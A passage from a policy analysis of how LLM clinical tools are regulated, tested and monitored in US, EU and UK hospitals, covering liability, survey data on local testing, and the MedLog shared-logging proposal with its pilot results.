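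English policy on AI summaries is stricter than US policy. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarize consultations is likely a medical device, while one that only transcribes them probably isn't.

In England, one NHS safety standard applies to makers of health software and another to the organizations that install it, including hospitals. Before a hospital starts using a system, a clinician trained in safety must oversee an assessment of the hazards it could pose there, and staff must revisit the assessment when the system changes. The law requires this local check, which covers risks and safeguards but needn't include a measured error rate.

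In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which took evidence until February 2026 and was due to recommend a new regulatory framework later that year.

| Regime | LLM tools covered | Evidence of local fit | Monitoring after installation | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Urgent alarms, advice to patients, some specific directives | Not for each hospital | Incident reports; more if the FDA makes it a condition | Mainly the maker |
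| US certified records | Predictive tools supplied with the record, until the repeal takes effect | Disclosure only | Disclosure of the maker's plans | Record company |
| Joint Commission certification | AI in use at the hospital | A process for validation | A process for monitoring | Hospitals that volunteer |
| EU device law | Tools intended to inform diagnosis or treatment | For the intended patients, not each hospital | Yes | Maker |
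| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Those that need a notified body | Partly, through duties on data and input | Yes | Maker and hospital |
| UK device law and NHS standards in England | Tools with a medical purpose, probably including generated summaries | A local hazard assessment | Yes | Maker and hospital |

### A summary tool that begins to suggest treatments

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarizes a patient's record before a clinic visit. An update adds a line at the end of the summary, such as "options for this patient's blood pressure", that lists three drugs and links to a guideline. The next version names a single drug. A later version interrupts the doctor with a warning that the patient needs treatment within the hour.

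In the United States, the plain summary needs no FDA review. The three options probably don't either, provided the doctor can see which guideline and which facts in the record they came from. The FDA refrains from enforcing its rules against the version that names one drug only if that drug is the only clinically appropriate choice, which is seldom true for high blood pressure. The urgent warning makes the tool a device, because the doctor has no time to review its basis. The supplier could therefore add treatment advice, which the hospital considers the riskiest step, without a new regulatory review.

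Before the repeal, the second version would probably have needed a model card if it came with certified health record software. A hospital with Joint Commission certification should treat the new advice as a new use under its own policy and test it, but a hospital without the certification can choose whether to do so.

In the EU, the same change from summarising to offering options would normally require a notified body to assess the product before the supplier could sell it for that purpose. In England, the supplier would have to extend its device documentation to cover the new purpose, and the hospital would have to redo its hazard assessment. If the hospital made the change itself by adding "suggest a treatment" to the tool's standing instructions, it could take on a manufacturer's duties in the EU and, from 2028, a supplier's duties under the AI Act.

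The law is least clear when a tool's behavior changes without anyone intending it. Most of these regimes start from the purpose that the maker states or advertises. If a new model begins adding unrequested treatment advice to summaries, the label still describes a summary tool. The FDA's discussion paper considers a similar problem, in which conversations start with general information and become more directive. Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make such advice count as less directive.

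A hospital can check whether an update has given the tool a new function by comparing the old and new versions on its stored cases. If none of 200 summaries recommended a drug before the update and 12 do afterwards, recommending drugs is a new function, and the hospital's earlier test did not measure how safely the tool does it.

### Who could be liable for an unnoticed decline

Suppose the tool's rate of serious errors rises from 2% to 4% after an update, and it handles 1,000 patients a month. Over six months, it makes about 120 additional serious errors. In one, it suggests a drug the patient is allergic to, and the doctor prescribes it.

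In the United States, the patient would most likely sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence. The doctor had the record and could have checked the allergy. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and in many states also for its own failure to keep equipment and procedures reasonably safe. Complying with federal rules wouldn't necessarily protect it, because a court can ask what a careful hospital would have done. The patient's lawyers could cite the Joint Commission's guidance, though voluntary, as evidence of that standard. A hospital that wrote a plan for monthly checks but never carried them out might find it especially hard to defend itself.

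A claim against the supplier is possible but harder. US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product whose maker can be liable without proof of negligence, and contracts with hospitals often limit suppliers' liability to them. The device exclusion also depends on doctors using their own judgment, which gives the supplier an obvious defence.

Relying on the doctor in this way is reasonable for a single bad recommendation but much less so for a gradual decline. A doctor who reads 25 of these summaries a month would encounter a serious error about once every two months before the update and about once a month after it, a change nobody could reliably notice from one clinic. The supplier and the hospital can compare thousands of outputs, so they are better placed to discover the decline. A rule that put more of the liability on them would give them more reason to look for it.

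The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker can be liable for a defect introduced by an update while it still controls the software. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as if it were the maker. Claims against hospitals and doctors still depend mostly on national law.

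In the United Kingdom, an NHS trust is usually liable for its staff's negligence. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is uncertain whether the act covers software delivered online.

Under any of these systems, the patient has to show that a fault caused the injury, and the parties will argue over whose fault it was. The EU directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and eases the burden of proof when a case is technically very complex. Elsewhere, a hospital will struggle to pass any of the blame to the supplier if it can't establish from its own files which version of the tool produced the summary, or how that version performed when it was last tested.

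## Who should do the checking and who has the means

Somebody needs time and skill to produce version records and test results, and the law mostly doesn't specify who that should be. US hospitals test some of their AI, but the national figures cover predictive models and vary a lot depending on what counts as a test.

### How much testing hospitals report

In 2023, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025). Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to test. Paige Nong, who led the study, warns that rural hospitals and others with few resources often buy off-the-shelf models that may have been designed for very different patients.

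The federal figures for 2024 come from the next edition of the same survey. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives two counts for each kind of check.

| Hospitals using predictive models that | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy for most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Tested accuracy for at least a few | 80% | 82% |
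| Tested bias for most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Tested bias for at least a few | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored most or all models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few after launch | Not asked | 79% |

The federal report's written findings use the looser count, which puts testing for accuracy at 82%. The 61% from 2023 almost certainly counts only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Measured that way in both years, testing rose by about eight points, not the 21 points that comparing the two figures suggests.

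Even the stricter count doesn't show that a model works at a particular hospital. Respondents reported what share of their models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could truthfully answer "all" if only a city hospital in the same group had run the tests. They weren't asked how many patients the tests included, when the tests were run or whether the models passed. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, yet 15% of respondents didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias.

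Whether hospitals test their models depends more on belonging to a hospital group than on size. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in groups had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. That 35-point gap was up from 22 points a year earlier. Small hospitals overall were nine points behind large ones.

No comparable national figure exists for LLMs. The 2025 survey results from Richwine and colleagues cover which hospitals use generative AI and who supplies it, but not whether anyone tests it. The closest evidence is from 2024, when Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of LLMs with how they checked their predictive models. Among hospitals that did none of the three checks for most of their models, 28% already had an LLM in the electronic health record. Among those that did all three, 40% had one and another 40% planned to add one within a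 year. Careful hospitals may have waited, but ownership could explain part of the pattern, because for-profit hospitals reported the most testing of predictive models and few of them had adopted LLMs by then.

Surveys of managers suggest that hospitals have set up committees faster than they have found money for the work. In the second quarter of 2025, 70% of health system finance chiefs had some process for governing AI, up from 41% in 2024, but only half had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which 22% were confident they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days.

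### The hospital, the supplier or someone else

The best argument for leaving the checks to the hospital is that it knows its patients. Its clinicians know how colleagues write notes, and they can often find out what happened to a patient. But the hospital may lack staff. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that even at the Mayo Clinic, the chief AI officer has found that maintaining clinical AI costs far more than expected. Hospitals aren't neutral either, since a manager who has promised the board savings from a tool has little reason to look for its faults.

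A supplier can do some checks much more cheaply than its customers. It knows when it has changed the model or the hidden instructions, it can test a new version before release, and one test can serve every hospital that uses the product. But a bad result hurts its sales, and it chooses the cases, the measure and what to publish. Those choices can affect the results even when nobody is dishonest. For example, Epic and Michigan got different results for Epic's first sepsis model, and Epic's definition of sepsis may explain much of the difference.

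An independent testing laboratory has no product to sell, and it can employ specialists whom a small hospital couldn't afford. It could also run competing products on the same cases so that buyers could compare them. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proposal for a national network of such laboratories. However, these laboratories lack local data. A laboratory's result describes the patients in its own collection and the version of the model it received, so it is a form of external validation, with all the limits that Van Calster and colleagues describe. A laboratory could instead have its graders apply its methods to each hospital's own records, but the cost would then rise with every hospital. If suppliers pay the fees, the laboratory also has a reason to please them.

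Hospitals could also pool their records of how a tool behaves. This would give them enough cases to find rare faults and to see whether a problem is local or widespread. The American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work with health data, recommended sharing data between institutions in its comments to the FDA, according to AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025). The main difficulty is getting hospitals to record the same things in the same way and to reveal their failures. A pooled average can also look fine even when the tool performs badly at one hospital.

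Each of these parties lacks something that another has, so dividing the duties makes more sense than relying on a single checker. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that an American Medical Association issue brief gives doctors, developers and health organizations distinct responsibilities.

### What hospitals ask of suppliers

The American Hospital Association gives the most detailed statement of the hospitals' position in its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), which responds to the FDA's request for comment on real-world performance. The association argues that suppliers must be responsible for the "ongoing integrity" of what they sell, because hospitals often can't inspect a model's workings to find its flaws. It wants standards that set performance measures for suppliers, specify which results should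 trigger further evaluation, and require suppliers to keep users informed about performance.

The association also wants the amount of checking to depend on risk, from an occasional retest for some devices to continuous surveillance for others. Checking harmless tools less often would leave clinicians more time for dangerous ones. The association adds that rural hospitals, critical access hospitals (a federal category for small, remote hospitals) and hospitals serving many poor patients may not have the staff to keep checking their tools. It asks federal agencies to develop training, technical help and possibly grants for these hospitals.

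This is a reasonable case, but the association would exempt administrative tools and clinical decision support that falls outside device law. It points out that hospitals often build such tools for one problem and use them for perhaps six months, so extra requirements could delay them until they were no longer needed. That is a good reason to exempt a hospital's own temporary tool, but not a commercial product that hundreds of hospitals use for years. Most LLM tools are outside device law, so the association's proposed supplier duties would not apply to them, even where bad advice could do serious harm.

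The association also wrote that many hospitals without the staff for monitoring had not deployed AI. That can no longer be assumed for LLMs. After adjusting for group membership, record supplier and other differences, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but only 3 points less likely to use generative AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

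At a July 2026 meeting held by CHIME, the professional association for hospital information officers, speakers said that checks before launch now work well but that checks afterwards are thin and have no budget. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes radiology tools that brought permanent training and oversight costs missing from the original business case. AI features also switch on inside products that a hospital already owns, so no committee reviews them. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, predicted that hospitals will have to choose suppliers partly by who monitors the product on their behalf. Only about 50 people attended, some of them sponsors, so the meeting is better evidence of what worries large health systems than of how common the problems are. *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026), which features medical information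 officers from Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins, also discusses supplier accountability after launch.

A hospital could write these requests into its contract with the supplier. For example, the supplier might have to grade 1,140 randomly chosen outputs from across its customers each quarter, report the error rate for each version, and warn every customer within two days if the rate of serious errors exceeds 3%. The hospital should also be able to have someone else regrade a sample, because otherwise only the supplier would be grading its own product.

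### How a shared log would work

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard record of AI use. The idea comes from syslog, a protocol that computers use to send event records to a central server. Every time a model runs, the software creates a record with nine fields.

| Field | Example for a discharge summary |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the request and an event number |
| Model | Name and version, and any databases it searched |
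| User | The doctor or program that made the request |
| Target | The patient |
| Inputs | Instructions and notes, or pointers to them |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Passages the tool retrieved and its intermediate steps |
| Outputs | The draft the doctor saw |
| Outcomes | A later event, such as a readmission |
| Feedback | The doctor's rating or comment |

The software opens the record when the request begins, so even a failed run is recorded, and the software can add outcomes weeks later. To save storage, a hospital can keep short records of every run and full details only for a sample, or for the period after an update. A clinic with very little equipment could start by recording only the header, model and output.

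Four health systems have tried MedLog, each on its own. At the University of California San Diego, it recorded 3,766 answers from an LLM that reads charts for a national measure of sepsis care. The system asked the LLM the same questions repeatedly, and the log showed how often the answers conflicted. Average agreement was 95.4%, but answers about whether a note meant that the patient had already left the hospital conflicted at least once for 36.6% of patients. A hospital can find such inconsistencies without grading the answers, but this check misses errors that a model repeats every time.

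The other three pilots used predictive models. In an intensive care unit in Bern, the log revealed a dangerous fault in a model that warns of organ failure. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under 2 hours old, but fell to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Doctors could have found the low score reassuring when it only meant that nobody had tested the patient recently. Researchers had looked for this problem before launch but found only a minor effect, because their test left out periods with missing measurements.

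At Mount Sinai in New York, the log covered 2.9 million predictions from an Epic model of which patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. Only 2,122 of the predictions were for evenings. A clinic with a hundredth of Mount Sinai's volume would have had about 21 evening predictions and little reason to examine them separately.

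### What pooled records could add

None of the pilots combined records from different health systems, so the main benefit of a shared log is still untested, but it could be large. Suppose 50 small hospitals use the same summary tool and each grades 60 outputs a quarter, for a total of 3,000. If a new fault affects one output in a thousand, a single hospital has a 6% chance of seeing it in a quarter, while the group has a 95% chance.

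A shared log could also help hospitals tell a supplier's fault from a local one. Suppose 30 of the hospitals have received an update and 20 haven't, and the normal rate of serious errors is 2%.

| | Updated hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs graded | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Serious errors | 72 (4%) | 24 (2%) |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about twice in a thousand quarters. A single hospital, by contrast, would expect its serious errors to rise from about one to about two, which it could not distinguish from chance. The hospitals still on the old version act as a control group, so a bad flu season or a new national guideline is a less likely explanation for the gap. The analysts should also compare each hospital with its own earlier results, in case the supplier updated the hospitals with harder patients first.

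The calculation depends on people grading the outputs, because a log records what the tool wrote but not whether it was right. Noori and colleagues also caution that outcomes are hard to link to a particular output, since a patient may be readmitted elsewhere or for an unrelated reason.

### Privacy and incentives

MedLog records contain identifiable patient information and details of how clinicians behave. Noori and colleagues would keep the full records inside each hospital and share only de-identified or combined results. The safest approach would be to share only counts, such as the numbers of outputs graded and errors found for each model version. Counts can show that a version has a problem but not what it is, so someone at the hospitals would still have to read the faulty cases. In a remote area, even a count of one patient with a rare disease could identify that person.

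Suppliers worry that a rival with enough recorded inputs and outputs could imitate a model or reconstruct its hidden instructions. Noori and colleagues therefore want technical safeguards and agreements against reverse engineering. Employees of Epic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind helped write the proposal, which suggests some interest from suppliers but doesn't commit the companies to anything.

Hospitals may hesitate to share a log that a patient's lawyer could use as evidence, although it could also help them trace an error to the supplier's update. Noori and colleagues argue that a log is worth having even if a hospital never shares it, and that hospitals which do share could learn how they compare with others. Past experience with reporting isn't encouraging. Although the United States spent heavily to get hospitals to adopt electronic records, in 2015, 96% of hospitals either claimed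 an exemption from reporting to specialized public health registries or didn't report to them.

A log would also miss much of the AI that clinicians use, because it can't record what a doctor asks a chatbot on a personal phone. When a moderator at the CHIME meeting asked who would be tempted to use their favourite personal AI at work if they could get away with it, almost everybody raised a hand. Once managers judge a tool by its logged errors, logging fewer errors may also be the easiest way to improve the figure.

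### A rural hospital that buys from its record supplier

Suppose an independent hospital with 20 beds buys a tool from its medical records supplier to draft discharge summaries. It discharges 180 patients a quarter, and its doctors can spare five hours to grade 60 of the drafts.

Paying for more graders would not let the hospital measure its own error rate quickly, because it has too few patients. If the doctors graded all 180 drafts in a quarter, which would take 15 hours, they would find about four serious errors at the normal rate of 2%. An alarm set at eight errors would go off by chance in about 3% of quarters. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would have only a 43% chance of going off in the first quarter. Reading every draft against the chart would still protect patients, because the doctors could correct the errors they found.

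The work could be divided as follows.

| Who | What they can supply | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Version numbers, notice of updates, a way back to the old version, error rates from similar small hospitals | A disinterested judgment, or knowledge of this hospital's services |
| Hospital | A list of local drugs, tests and transfer rules; about 20 dangerous test cases; 60 graded drafts a quarter | A precise error rate |
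| Independent laboratory | A grading form, training for graders, an outside check of the supplier's results | Regular access to local charts |
| Shared log | Early warning of rare faults and bad updates | Warning of a fault that only this hospital has |

The supplier would have to build the log into its product, because a hospital this small is unlikely to have engineers who could add one. The hospital would spend its five hours on the dangerous cases and on the kinds of patients the supplier's tests probably left out, such as those it transfers to a larger hospital by air. It should choose at least some drafts at random if it wants to contribute to a pooled error rate.

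This arrangement can miss errors caused by a change at this hospital alone. Suppose the hospital opens a rehabilitation service, and the tool starts to leave the therapists' instructions out of one summary in 20. The supplier's national error rate wouldn't change, and the other hospitals in the log wouldn't have the problem. If 15 of the 180 patients each quarter are in rehabilitation, the error would appear less than once a quarter on average. Only the hospital's doctors are in a position to catch it, so they should compare every rehabilitation summary with the chart for the first few months. This would take little more than an hour a quarter.

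No one is required to pay for the rest of the arrangement. A hospital group could spread the cost over its members, but an independent hospital would need support from a larger neighbour, a state network or a grant. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build the capacity to use AI. If a hospital has no such help and the supplier won't share its results, it can still limit the tool to drafts that a doctor has time to check in full, though it would save less time than it hoped.
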